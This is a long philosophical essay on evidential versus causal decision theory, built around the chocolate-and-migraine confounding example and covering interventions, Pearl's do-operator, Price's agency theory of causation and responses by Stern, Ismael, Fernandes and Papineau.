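As with Dohrn's proposal, the sufferer has to know what causes what. She should ignore the connection between S and eating chocolate but keep the connection between eating it and enjoyment, because otherwise she would have no reason to eat it. A causalist can easily explain why this fiction is useful, since it removes the influence of earlier causes on the act and leaves the act's effects in place. An evidentialist needs an explanation that doesn't start from the distinction between an act's causes and its effects. She could look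 for one in experiments, where a researcher who assigns chocolate by tossing a coin actually breaks the connection between eating it and S.

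## Choices compared with randomised experiments and interventions

To find out whether chocolate causes migraines, a doctor would toss a coin for each participant and ask those who got heads to eat chocolate and those who got tails to abstain, rather than simply compare people who eat it with people who don't. If the migraine sufferer could think of her own choice as if a coin had settled it, she would have a reason to give S the same credence whichever option she considers.

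### What random assignment does

Suppose that 1,000 people take part in the trial and that 300 of them have S, as in the general population. Nothing connects the coin with S, so about half of the people with S end up in each group. The expected counts are these:

| | Assigned to eat | Of these, get a migraine | Assigned to abstain | Of these, get a migraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With S | 150 | 135 | 150 | 135 |
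| Without S | 350 | 35 | 350 | 35 |
| Everyone | 500 | 170 | 500 | 170 |

In both groups, 170 out of 500 people get a migraine, a rate of 0.34. In the original population, the rates were 0.605 for eaters and 0.177 for abstainers. S still makes the participants want chocolate and gives them migraines, but it no longer affects who eats chocolate.

The trial also lets us distinguish the two worlds, which we could not do from the original table. If chocolate triggered S, we would expect about 303 migraines among the 500 eaters and 89 among the 500 abstainers, the same rates as in the population. An evidentialist who has seen the results can therefore tell from the frequencies which world she is in, although the trial's designer had to assume that the coin had no causal link with S.

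The trial works only if people follow the instructions they are assigned by coin toss. Suppose that in the group assigned to abstain, 30 per cent of those with S eat chocolate anyway, as do 5 per cent of those without it. Then 72 per cent of the people in that group who eat chocolate have S, compared with 24 per cent of those who abstain. Whether they eat chocolate is therefore evidence about S, even though the coin toss still isn't.

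### The do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between seeing someone eat chocolate and making her eat it. It starts from a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. In the chocolate case, one arrow runs from S to eating and another from S to migraine. If A is what the person does and M is whether she gets a migraine, the graph lets us write the probability of any combination as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

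P(S, A, M) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(M | S)

To represent an intervention that makes her eat, we delete the arrow from S to A, drop the factor P(A | S), and set A to "eat". Everything else stays as it was. Pearl writes this intervention as do(eat), and it gives

P(M | do(eat)) = (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34.

The sum for do(abstain) is the same. If we merely see her eat, we keep the arrow, and her eating becomes evidence about S:

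P(M | eat) = (0.632 × 0.9) + (0.368 × 0.1) = 0.605.

The two calculations differ only in the weight they give to S, as do the causal and evidential rules. The do-operator therefore gives the same values as the causal rule, −2.4 for eating and −3.4 for abstaining. If chocolate triggered S, there would be no arrow into eating to delete, and do(eat) would give S a weight of 0.605.

When we delete an arrow, the agent keeps what she already knows about herself. If she is certain that she has a craving, her credence in S stays at 0.794 whichever act we impose. If she seems to have a craving but her introspection is only 90 per cent accurate, her credence in S is 0.66 for both acts. The tickle defence failed for this second agent because her own act was still evidence about her craving, whereas an imposed act would not be.

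### One formula for both theories

Glymour and Meek used graphs like these in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) to argue that much of the debate between the two decision theories is misplaced. They distinguished conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. In the chocolate case, the event is the sufferer's eating, and the action is an intervention that makes her eat. We can add the intervention to the graph as a further cause of eating, with no causes of its own. Both sides can then use the evidential formula. If the sufferer thinks of her act as one more event in the graph, she conditions on that event and should abstain. If she thinks of it as an intervention, she conditions on the intervention and should eat. On this view, the two sides agree about what makes a choice rational but disagree about whether a choice is an ordinary event in the graph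 or an intervention.

This would suit an evidentialist if it kept her rule and changed only the description of her options, but it is not obvious that she is still using that rule. Under the usual definition, a probability conditional on an intervention makes sense only if the intervention has a probability above zero. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that Glymour and Meek assume that the agent is not actually intervening and treat the interventions as merely hypothetical. She would then be asking what would happen if she did something she gives no credence to, and that question belongs more naturally to the causal theory. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that probabilities after an intervention can be understood as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Even so, the sufferer needs to give some credence to intervening if she is to rely on her ordinary conditional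 credences.

She may well be unsure whether she is intervening. Let r be her credence that her choice is an intervention, and suppose that people who intervene eat chocolate as often as everyone else. If she conditions only on whether she eats or abstains, her choice changes her credence in S by 0.535 × (1 − r). This is below the threshold of 0.125 only if r is above about 0.77. If a migraine were worth −100, r would have to be almost 0.98.

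An outside influence on her choice is not enough to make it an intervention in the required sense. Suppose the doctors' announcement that chocolate is harmless encourages everyone to eat it, so that 90 per cent of people with S and 60 per cent of people without S now do. The announcement has changed what people do, but the arrow from S to eating remains. Her credence in S would be 0.39 if she ate and 0.10 if she abstained, so under the evidential rule she should still abstain. *Taking Control* (Strandin 2020) explains that a voluntary action can also fail to meet the conditions for an intervention, while a natural event that involves no agent can meet them.

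In experiments, researchers supply the missing cause themselves. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* discusses people who would normally take something out of concern for their health. In the experiment, they take it because the researchers pay them to, so taking it is no sign that they are more health-conscious than the control group. The migraine sufferer isn't paid to eat chocolate, so if she eats it, the most likely explanation is that she wanted it, and S may be why she wanted it.

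Stern describes a reply that makes the sufferer's credence r irrelevant. On this view, a choice is genuine only if the other factors in the graph don't cause it, and the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. She should therefore ask what is likely if she intervenes to eat and if she intervenes to abstain, even if she is fairly sure that she will do neither. She can use her actual credences for this, so the reply changes her rule less than Hitchcock's fiction does. But its advice is for a situation she may think she isn't in. If she thinks her craving will probably determine whether she eats, the theory gives her no separate advice for that case.

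### Interventions that still carry news

Stern also argues that an agent can be certain she is intervening and still have reason to treat her act as evidence about things it doesn't cause. The opposing argument relies on an axiom, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, roughly, two variables in a graph are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they share an effect that we have taken into account. The intervention has no causes in the graph, so it should be independent of S.

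The last exception matters when the agent already knows about something her act helps to cause. Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if the cause is their mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition. The woman would slightly dislike smoking, and it can't change her baby's genes. But her smoking would explain the low weight and so make the genetic condition less likely.

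The effect can be large. Suppose that one baby in ten has the condition, and that nine in ten of those are underweight whether or not the mother smokes. Among the other babies, suppose that half are underweight if the mother smokes and one in ten if she doesn't. Once a mother knows that her baby will be underweight, her credence that it has the condition should be 0.17 if she smokes and 0.5 if she doesn't. These credences would not change if a coin had decided whether she smoked, because random assignment makes smoking independent of the condition among all babies, but not among the underweight ones.

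Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends Glymour and Meek's approach to "exotic" situations involving crystal balls or time travellers, although oracles are rare and one could reasonably set such cases aside.

Stern's other problem can arise in ordinary life. The causal Markov condition applies to objective probabilities, and an agent who is unsure what those are can have credences that violate it. In Stern's example, two meteorologists treat rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai as unconnected. One gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the other gives each 0.4. If you trust the two meteorologists equally and then see rain in New Orleans, you should become more confident in the first, and so raise your credence that the air in Shanghai is bad from 0.6 to about 0.67.

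The same thing can happen to the migraine sufferer. Suppose two doctors have studied patients like her, and both tell her that her choice is an intervention and independent of S. The first thinks she has a 0.5 chance of having S and a 0.8 chance of choosing chocolate. The second puts these chances at 0.1 and 0.2. She trusts them equally, so her credence in S is 0.3. If she eats the chocolate, the first doctor is probably right, and her credence in S should rise to 0.42. If she abstains, it should fall to 0.18. The difference of 0.24 is nearly twice the threshold, so under the evidential rule she should abstain, although she is certain that S has no influence on her choice.

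Stern mentions one way to resist this, which Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu seem to favour: the agent should keep the two sets of probabilities separate instead of averaging them. Her choice is then independent of S in each set. Stern accepts that this is sometimes reasonable, but not that it is compulsory. Someone who trusts the two doctors equally can average their figures, just as she would for a coin that is either fair or two-headed.

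Stern's own solution is to restrict what counts as a genuine choice. The problem disappears if both doctors agree about how likely she is to eat, because her eating then gives her no reason to trust one more than the other. One way to guarantee this is what Stern calls Chance Transparency, which requires her to know the chance of each option while she is deciding, whatever that chance is. A stricter condition, Chance Indifference, requires every option to have the same chance, which is 0.5 if she has two options.

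Only the stricter condition also deals with the oracle. If the pregnant woman is equally likely to smoke or not before she hears the prophecy, then on the figures above, hearing it raises the chance that she will smoke to 0.75. Her options no longer have equal chances, so by this standard she has no genuine choice. Stern thinks this condition gives an evidentialist enough to reach the causal theory's verdicts, but doesn't claim that it is true and allows that it may be naive. It seems too demanding in the migraine case. If the sufferer has a strong craving, her chance of eating is presumably well above 0.5, but most people would still say that she has a choice. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the no-credence view, since both of Stern's conditions work by giving the agent a definite credence in her own act.

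### How people think about their own choices

People may treat their choices as interventions whether or not philosophers would count them as such. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that people make deliberate decisions by imagining an intervention in a simplified causal model. Hagmayer and Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, reported four experiments. In the first two, participants read about a choice and based their decision on its causal structure rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. People who reason this way would tell the migraine sufferer to eat chocolate if S is a common cause and to abstain if chocolate triggers S, even though the frequencies are the same in both cases.

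Saito and Shimazaki, in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested another prediction they drew from the theory, that people rely on a causal model's structure and ignore its numbers, such as how common a cause is. They varied this base rate and asked participants to judge probabilities given a deliberate choice, an intervention and an observation. Ignoring the base rate would do little harm in the chocolate case, because increasing the share of people with S from 30 to 60 per cent would raise the probability of a migraine from 0.34 to 0.58 for both options.

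These experiments help explain why giving up chocolate seems pointless to most people. They give less support to the claim that an evidential theory is enough, because the participants seem to have reached their answers by thinking about causes. They also don't show whether people are right to treat their choices this way. Hagmayer and Sloman discuss self-deception as an example of faulty causal inference in choice, and the students in the cold-water experiment seem to have made that kind of mistake.

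### Price's random-assignment test

Price argues that an agent should count only the correlations that would remain if a random device chose for her. More exactly, her credence in each outcome given each act should equal the probability that the outcome would have if the device had assigned her that act. Price doesn't require her to believe that her act is an intervention.

In the medical cases, the test gives the same answer as causal decision theory, which is to eat the chocolate. If a coin toss decided who ate chocolate and who abstained, nobody would expect S to be less common among those who abstained, so they would miss the chocolate without being any healthier on average. Price observes that causalists already agree with this, so the test gives both sides a common way to sort the cases.

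In Newcomb's problem, whether the correlation between choice and payoff survives random assignment depends on how the predictor works. Price first imagines a seer who foresees what each player will do even when a random process decides it. Suppose a computer randomly assigns half of the players to take one box and half to take both. If the seer is right 99 per cent of the time, the players assigned to one box still end up far richer on average. The correlation survives, so Price thinks the agent should take one box.

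Now suppose the predictor is a psychologist who studies the players' personalities and is right 99 per cent of the time when they choose for themselves. Personality doesn't predict what a computer will pick, so the million will be in the box equally often for players assigned to one box and players assigned to both. Those assigned to both will therefore get $1,000 more on average. So under Price's test the agent should take both boxes, even though one-boxers are much richer among people who chose for themselves. Price accepts this, and says that the more realistic we make the predictor, the less likely the correlation is to survive.

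The test can be hard to apply. In Nozick's original version of the problem, the predictor penalises anyone who chooses by a random method, so using a random device changes what we wanted to measure. Price also concedes that we can never be certain that a device is truly random, because it might share a hidden common cause with the outcome. He regards random experiments as fallible but still the best guide we have.

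### Does the test justify the independence claim?

According to the test, the sufferer should use 0.34 as her credence in a migraine for both options. She has figures for people who were assigned chocolate and for people who chose it. Because she is making the decision herself, not leaving it to a coin, she seems to belong with those who chose. An evidentialist needs to explain why she should use the figures for the assigned group.

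A causalist can justify both the test and Hitchcock's fiction by distinguishing the act's causes from its effects, but Price can't do this without first relying on causes. Instead, he appeals to the agent's authority over what she will do, which he thinks lets her ignore predictions about herself.

Price supports this with the bilking argument. Suppose someone claims that an agent's act is tied to an earlier fact that she could find out about. Once she knew the fact, she could do the opposite of what the claim implies. So, Price concludes, she can't believe in such a tie while she is free to break it. This works well against a perfect correlation, but the correlation in the chocolate case is much weaker. If the sufferer learned that she had S and then abstained, she would join the 20 per cent of people with S who abstain anyway. The correlation would weaken noticeably only if many people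 with S did the same.

Price considers whether an act could be non-causally correlated with something the agent could never find out about in advance. He replies that such a correlation would count as causal on his account of causation. He adds that it would also pass the random test, because letting a random device decide is a special case of deliberation.

The second reply doesn't seem to work. In the uneven result of the imagined survey, 60 per cent of those who ate had S, compared with 10 per cent of those who abstained. If a coin had decided for the same 1,000 people, 30 per cent of each group would have had S. So a correlation can hold among people who deliberate and disappear when a coin decides for them. Price could say that the people in the survey should have ignored the correlation while deliberating. That may be right, but it repeats the independence claim, and the test doesn't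 provide an argument for that claim.

The test is still useful for describing, in a form that researchers can often check, which correlations a defender of the independence claim wants the agent to ignore. It might also support a more modest argument. The sufferer could ask whether she has more in common with the trial participants or with people who ate when they felt like it, and give some weight to each set of figures. On the earlier calculation, she would need to put about 77 per cent of the weight on the trial before the evidential rule favoured eating. Whether she should depends on what she knows about herself, so the answer could differ from person to person.

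### When the agent's inclination matters

Treating one's own choice as a coin toss can also throw away useful information. Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl gave an example in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015). In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how often each one pays. In their version, a casino has two kinds of machine. Which one a gambler feels like playing depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking, although he doesn't realise this. The casino does, and sets the chances of winning accordingly. Asterisks mark the machine that gamblers naturally pick:

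| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who play the machine they feel like playing win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. If an inspector assigns the machines at random, each pays out 30 per cent of the time. Neither set of figures is a reason to prefer one machine to the other.

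He can do much better by noticing which machine he is about to play. If he feels drawn to machine 1, he is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. In those cases, machine 1 pays 15 per cent of the time on average and machine 2 pays 45 per cent. If he feels drawn to machine 2, these rates are swapped. He should therefore play the machine he doesn't feel like playing, which wins three times as often as following his inclination and 1.5 times as often as choosing by coin toss. A learner can discover this without knowing about the drink or the lights, by recording each machine's results separately for each inclination.

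Under random assignment, Price's test gives 0.30 for both machines if we apply it to gamblers in general, but 0.15 for one and 0.45 for the other if we apply it only to gamblers who feel drawn to machine 1. An evidentialist should prefer the second version because it uses more of the agent's evidence. In the chocolate case, restricting the test to people who crave chocolate doesn't change the advice, because their probability of a migraine is 0.735 whichever act a coin assigns.

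The gambler's inclination plays the same part here as the craving in the tickle defence. But the hidden state must not influence how he then acts on it. If drunk gamblers were more likely than sober ones not to make the choice they judged best, the final choice would again be evidence of drunkenness, even for a gambler who knew exactly what his inclination was.

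## Causes as correlations that hold for a free agent

The migraine sufferer has to decide which correlations to ignore when she chooses. Price thinks the answer also explains what a cause is. On his view, A causes B when the two are correlated and stay correlated if an agent controls A. He proposed this in 1991 to repair theories that define a cause as something that makes its effect more probable. Those theories have trouble with spurious correlations, and he argued that they could avoid it by appealing to agents and effective strategies. If he is right, people get the idea of a cause by asking which correlations would hold if they acted freely, so someone who asks that question isn't borrowing the idea from causal decision theory.

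The account starts from a regularity, meaning that two kinds of thing tend to occur together. To find out whether it is causal, and in which direction, we imagine an agent controlling each of them in turn. The chocolate case contains three things that she might control:

| What the agent controls | What remains correlated with it | What it causes |
|---|---|---|
| S | Chocolate and migraine | Both |
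| Eating chocolate | Neither S nor migraine | Neither |
| Migraine | Neither S nor chocolate | Neither |

To control S, she would need a drug that produces it. People who took the drug would eat chocolate and get migraines more often than people without S. To control migraine, she might use flashing lights. People who got migraines from the lights would be no more likely than anyone else to have S or to have eaten chocolate.

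Price can agree with Cartwright that two worlds with the same frequencies might differ in their causal laws, since he distinguishes them by what would happen if an agent took control. His account therefore includes many associations that nobody has observed, and he has to explain how we know what would happen under an agent's control in cases where no agent has taken control.

### A Berlin childhood and a craving for doughnuts

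In *The practical arrow*, Price works through an example in both directions. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave doughnuts as adults. For illustration, suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults grew up in Berlin, and that 140 of them have the craving, as do 160 of the other 800. A Berlin childhood then raises the probability of the craving from 0.2 to 0.7. The craving is also evidence of a Berlin childhood, because 47 per cent of the people with it grew up in Berlin, compared with 9 per cent of those without it.

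In the first case, an agent controls the childhood by choosing to raise a child in Berlin. Price supposes that the craving for doughnuts still reliably follows, so the childhood causes the craving. The correlation would instead be spurious if Berlin families merely happened to pass on a sweet tooth, because a child from elsewhere whom an agent raised there would then have no special liking for doughnuts.

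Now suppose an experimenter produces the craving for doughnuts in adults. Her action comes just before the craving, in place of whatever normally leads to one. If she picks her subjects without regard to their backgrounds, 20 per cent of them will have grown up in Berlin, the same share as among the people she leaves alone. The craving is no longer correlated with a Berlin childhood, so it doesn't cause one.

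The experimenter acts on other people, so her own upbringing doesn't matter, and this avoids the worry that the sufferer's choice might come from S. But if she recruited all her subjects outside a Berlin school reunion, nearly all the people with artificial cravings would be Berliners, and the correlation would be stronger than before. Price therefore can't count everything an agent does as control. He allows that the agent may have to be "highly idealised", and notes that this idealisation is a step towards the more exact idea of an intervention.

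### Why causes come before their effects

Fundamental physics doesn't seem to give causes a direction in time. *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (Fernandes 2016) illustrates this with 26 billiard balls. Newton's laws relate the positions and velocities of all the balls at one time to those at another. They don't single out the movement of one ball as the cause of another's, and in the relevant respects they work equally well forwards and backwards. Yet we think causes normally come before their effects.

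According to Price, effects come after their causes because people deliberate before they act. When we imagine controlling an event, we imagine ourselves just before it, and our decision replaces whatever would normally have led up to it. This breaks the event's usual correlations with the past but leaves its correlations with the future. Since effects are whatever remains correlated with the event we control, they come later.

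The explanation doesn't make the direction of causation an accident. Many large-scale processes run only one way (an ice cube melts in warm water but never re-forms), a pattern physicists call a thermodynamic asymmetry. Price thinks that agents like us depend on this asymmetry for our existence and get our own direction in time from it. But he thinks an agent's direction in time could differ from the asymmetry's. In 1996 he imagined God intervening in the world from the future. Such an intervention would come after the thing it controlled, so it would break that thing's connections with later events and leave its connections with earlier ones in place, and for such an agent effects would come before their causes.

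Michael Dummett, whose work on affecting the past Price often uses, disagreed with him about this. Dummett imagined intelligent trees that can watch but not act, in a world where everything runs backwards. A sapling shrinks to a pip, an apple forms around it, and the apple rolls along the ground and jumps up to a branch. The trees could use later events, but not earlier ones, to explain why the apple began to roll when it did. Dummett concluded that the asymmetry between causes and effects is objective, and that observers could notice it without acting. He also thought that such observers would have a different idea of a cause from ours, which we could have reached only by starting from our own voluntary actions.

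Price can accept that the trees would notice an asymmetry, but he would say it was the thermodynamic one. If agents whose own time ran the other way could intervene in the backwards world, by his account they would find that their acts affected what was later for them, even though the best explanations in that world run in the opposite direction. The disagreement is partly about which of these asymmetries should count as causation, and the example of the trees can't settle that.

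### Price and Ismael on affecting the past

Price wrote *The practical arrow* as a commentary on work by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, and the exchange appeared in 2025. Ismael wants to explain why we feel that we can affect the future but not the past, which she calls the practical arrow. She agrees with the physicist Roger Penrose that knowing less about the future isn't enough to explain this feeling. A person can be ignorant of something without feeling that it is up to her.

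Ismael's explanation combines thermodynamics with the fact that we are part of the world we think about. The world contains records of the past, such as footprints on a beach, but no comparable records of the future. Someone about to walk across the sand can therefore expect to leave footprints, and can choose where to walk with that in mind. Ismael says she derives this without assuming a direction of causation.

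The other part of the explanation is what Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, calls interference, where a fact isn't settled until someone represents it. For example, a forecast of an election result can change how people vote, and a computer can't correctly answer "no" when someone asks whether its next answer will be "no". Ismael contrasts interference with two more familiar problems. If a wall blocks my view, there is a fact behind it that I don't know. If I open the fridge to see whether the light is on, I change whether it's on, but there was already a fact about that before I opened the door.

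Price objects that a being could have all of this without being an agent. He returns to the angels in *Wings of Desire*, giving each a single Berliner to watch and predict. He then supposes that their predictions affect the Berliners in ways the angels can't foresee, so that a prediction sometimes makes itself false. The angels now have to allow for interference, but they have no preferences about what happens and make no decisions. In the last version, the observer is a mind that watches and predicts its own body in this way. It knows its thoughts affect what its body does but has no sense of being in control.

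Price doesn't regard this as a real disagreement, since Ismael clearly has agents in mind. His more serious complaint is that she explains why we can affect the future but not why we can't affect the past. An act can be evidence about either one. A walk across the beach is evidence of footprints to come, and a choice of doughnut can be evidence about the agent's childhood. Price thinks we need the fact that the agent deliberates before she acts to explain why she can use the first connection but not the second.

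Ismael takes Price to be saying that her picture of agency is too thin, and says she accepts only some of what her critics say. She finds the angels a useful contrast with us because we can't separate our thoughts from the rest of the world, as a pure observer could. What we think affects what we do, and what we do affects everything around us. This contrast fits the angels who only watch better than those whose predictions disturb the people they watch.

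Ismael and Price agree on more than their exchange might suggest. Ismael says her ideas come from Price's work, and she gives an example that supports his view of probability. Two chess players can see the whole board and have the same information. Black predicts White's next move from White's past play, but decides its own moves rather than predicting them. Ismael thinks the players should therefore have different probabilities for what happens next. The example shows how a point of view can affect probabilities even when the evidence about the board is the same. But it doesn't show that Black should treat its own move as independent of facts it can't see, and the migraine sufferer needs a reason to treat their own action that way.

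### Deciding on one thing for the sake of another

Price says that causes precede effects because deliberation precedes action, but he leaves open why deliberation comes first. Fernandes tries to explain this as part of her own account. She holds that A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in what she calls proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For instance, taking an umbrella is a cause of Tamsin's staying dry because her deciding to take it in order to stay dry would be good evidence that she will.

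Fernandes explains why deliberation comes before decision by an asymmetry in what agents can know, which she explains by statistical mechanics, the part of physics that derives the behaviour of heat and gases from the motions of particles. Her account therefore uses physics to explain the direction of causation, and agency to explain why we care about it. According to Fernandes, accounts based on physics alone can pick out the right relations but can't justify calling them causal, because they don't explain why those relations should matter to us. She makes a similar complaint about James Woodward's theory of interventions, which defines control and causation in the same terms and so can't use one to explain why the other matters.

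Fernandes's claim is more cautious than Price's in one way, because she presents the link between causes and evidence as a biconditional (one holds exactly when the other does) and doesn't mainly aim to reduce causes to anything else. She also intends it to describe causal relations themselves, not only our concept of them. An evidentialist could use the biconditional to argue that causal and evidential reasoning agree for any agent who deliberates properly. But because of the uneven survey result, Fernandes has to count some decisions as improper. Her account is informative only if she can say what is improper about them without mentioning what abstaining causes.

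### Earthquakes and colours

Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can control continental plates. Menzies and Price discussed this example because it seems to show that a cause need not be a means to anything. They replied that when an agent can use one event to bring about another, she can do so because of the situation's intrinsic features. If a situation that nobody can control has the same features, we can infer that it involves causation too. Seismologists can make small blocks of rock slip in a laboratory, and the plates may be similar enough to those blocks for us to infer that friction between plates causes earthquakes.

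This reply plausibly explains how people learn about earthquakes, but it is less convincing as an account of what makes the claim about the earthquake true. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s article on causation and manipulability points out that a small model can look like the real thing and still fail to scale up. To know which similarities matter, a seismologist apparently has to know which features of the blocks make them slip, which is causal knowledge. Menzies and Price insisted that the relevant features were not causal, but the seismologist still has to identify them.

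Another objection is that causes shouldn't depend on human abilities. Menzies and Price answered it by comparing causation with colour. On a traditional view, a strawberry is red if it would look red to a normal person in good light. This explains redness by reference to people, but a strawberry in a dark cupboard is still red, and there were red things before there were people. Philosophers call such properties secondary qualities, which is why Menzies and Price used the phrase in their title. A referee asked Price whether his view implied that there was no causal dependence before there were agents. He answered that causal dependence existed then too, just as there were chances before any creature had credences.

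The comparison with colour deals with the charge that causes would disappear if people did. It also makes differences in strength unimportant, since a weak agent and a strong one can both ask what would happen if someone moved the plates. But colour also depends on what kind of observer is looking. A creature with different eyes might sort strawberries and leaves together, and it isn't obvious that either of us would be wrong. The corresponding creature for causation is the agent who intervenes from the future, for whom Price's account reverses causes and effects. People who think that the friction would have come first and been the cause for any observer will see this as a reason to reject the account. Price sees it as a discovery about what causal direction consists in.

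### Causal belief as expert advice

The version of the account that bears most directly on decision theory compares causation with chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads should normally have a credence of 0.5 in heads. David Lewis called this rule the Principal Principle, and held that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could guide credences in this way. Ned Hall compared chance to an expert who is good at judging what a given piece of evidence shows, as opposed to one who simply knows a lot of facts.

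Price gives causation the same role, except that its advice is about conditional credences. On this proposal, B causally depends on A just in case an expert agent who cared about B, and was working out the evidential value of bringing about A, would take it that

P(B | A) ≠ P(B).

Price calls this view EviCausalism. It defines causal dependence partly by its role in guiding an agent's conditional credences. He summarizes the resulting relation between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) as "CDT = EDT + CP". CP is the principle that an agent's causal beliefs should guide the credences in outcomes given acts that she uses in deliberation.

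Suppose the doctors tell the migraine sufferer that S is a common cause and that chocolate has no effect. Under CP, she should have the same credence in a migraine whether or not she eats the chocolate, so the evidential rule favours eating. If the doctors tell her instead that chocolate triggers S, she should have a higher credence in a migraine if she eats, and the rule favours abstaining. In both cases she reaches the causal theory's answer using the evidential formula.

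Price still finds the causal theory useful, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and a causal belief gives them the practical result directly. He compares this to the difference between learning that the thing in the bushes is a large, hungry carnivore with sharp claws and learning that it is very dangerous. Programmers similarly find it easier to work in a high-level language than in machine code. A doctor who says "chocolate doesn't cause migraine" saves the sufferer from working out how her own choice bears on S.

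Price thinks this convenience can mislead us. We recognise causes by familiar marks, such as coming before their effects and being connected to them. In an unfamiliar situation, those marks may no longer show what an agent's act is evidence for, and we may follow them anyway. Price allows two responses to such cases, including some versions of Newcomb's problem. We can say that causation there is stranger than we thought, or we can keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" and make an exception to the causal rule. He thinks the agent should do the same thing either way.

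Causal decision theory also tries to settle together what to do given one's credences and which credences to have given one's beliefs about causes. Price thinks it is clearer to keep these questions separate, since an act can be sensible relative to foolish beliefs. On this view, an agent who ignored the doctors and abstained would have made a mistake about probability, not in choosing.

However, a causalist can accept CP as good advice without accepting the definition. She can say that chocolate doesn't cause migraine, that this is a fact about human bodies, and that this fact is why the sufferer should set her two credences equal. To show that causal decision theory rests on the evidential theory, Price needs the stronger claim that a relation is causal because it guides credences in this way.

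Price argues for the stronger claim by saying that it explains why causal beliefs matter to choice. He quotes Papineau on a similar problem about chance. An agent wants good results, not merely a high probability of them, and Papineau thought nobody had explained why she should therefore choose the act that makes good results most probable. Price thinks this is puzzling only if we first describe chance as a feature of the world and then ask how it bears on decisions. If we begin with the role of probability in decisions, he says, nothing is left to explain. He likewise asks causalists to show that knowing about the relation they call causation could guide a rational choice.

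That is a fair demand, and a causalist who answers "because causing good results is how one gets them" hasn't said much. But Price's own answer is hard to apply to the sufferer who has seen the uneven survey result. He says that in ordinary cases, someone with firm causal beliefs who is still confused about the evidence doesn't properly grasp the concept of a cause. The sufferer seems to grasp it, since she agrees that abstaining won't prevent S, but she also has figures showing that people with her motive who abstain have S less often. Price must say either that those figures don't apply to her while she deliberates, which is the independence claim again, or that she doesn't understand the word "cause", which is hard to believe.

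### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The examples so far concern regularities. People also make causal claims about single past events, which are harder for the account to explain. Suppose Suzy throws a stone at a bottle and the bottle shatters. Any onlooker would say that her throw caused the shattering. But it makes no sense for the onlooker to ask how probable the shattering would be if he brought about that throw himself, because the throw is over and he is already certain that the bottle broke.

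Two natural repairs are to ask what the onlooker's credences would have been just before the throw, or to ask about throws of that general kind. Either would work if Suzy were the only one throwing. Now suppose that Billy throws a stone at the same moment, slightly less hard. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't.

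Suppose Suzy and Billy each hit an intact bottle 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Before the throws, an onlooker who knew that Billy would throw would have a credence of 0.95 that the bottle would shatter if Suzy held back, and 0.9975 if she threw. The same figures apply to Billy's throw if the onlooker knows that Suzy will throw. The difference is small, and it is the same for both throws. If neither ever missed, there would be no difference, and neither throw would count as a cause. Considering throws in general doesn't help either, since throwing stones at bottles tends to break them, and this applies to Billy's throw as well as Suzy's.

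An agency theorist could look at the intermediate steps. Suzy's throw led to her stone hitting the bottle, and hitting a bottle with a stone is a good way to break it, whereas Billy's stone never hit it. This is more promising, but it relies on tracing causation along a chain of events, which has well-known exceptions. It also doesn't help with causes that make their effects less likely. If a squirrel kicks away a golf ball that is rolling towards the hole, and the slope happens to curve the ball back in, the kick is a cause of the hole-in-one, although nobody who wanted a hole-in-one would arrange for the kick. A detailed enough description of the kick and the slope might make the result likely after all, but the theorist would need a way to choose the right description without already knowing what caused what.

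Other theories of causation also have trouble with these examples, so the examples don't favour a rival to Price's account. They do count against treating it as a full description of how people use the word "cause", but they matter less for decision theory. In a version where robots that never miss throw the stones for Suzy and Billy, someone who wants the bottle broken can switch Suzy's robot off. Leaving it on will cause the bottle to break, in the ordinary sense, but if it were off, Billy's robot would break the bottle anyway. The person choosing therefore has no reason to prefer either option. Choosing by the probabilities gives the right result, even though they don't show which stone will break the bottle.

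### Causal direction without an agent

Papineau gave a rival explanation of causal direction in *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?* (1992), which he introduced as a "mirror image" of Price's paper. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who noticed that separate effects of a common cause tend to occur together, and that this correlation disappears once the cause is held fixed. Separate causes of a common effect are usually uncorrelated. We might be able to use this difference to determine which way causation runs without referring to agents.

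A factor that screens off a correlation between two others may be their common cause or a middle link in a causal chain between them, as Papineau's 1992 paper points out. A wider set of correlations can distinguish the two cases. In Papineau's example, if anxiety and weight are each correlated with high blood pressure but not with each other, high blood pressure can't be causing them both, because they would then tend to vary together. If no common cause is missing from the data, anxiety and weight must each be causes of high blood pressure.

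In his 2025 paper, Papineau shows how to turn this reasoning into a definition. A causes B if and only if

- A is correlated with B,
- everything correlated with A is correlated with B, and
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

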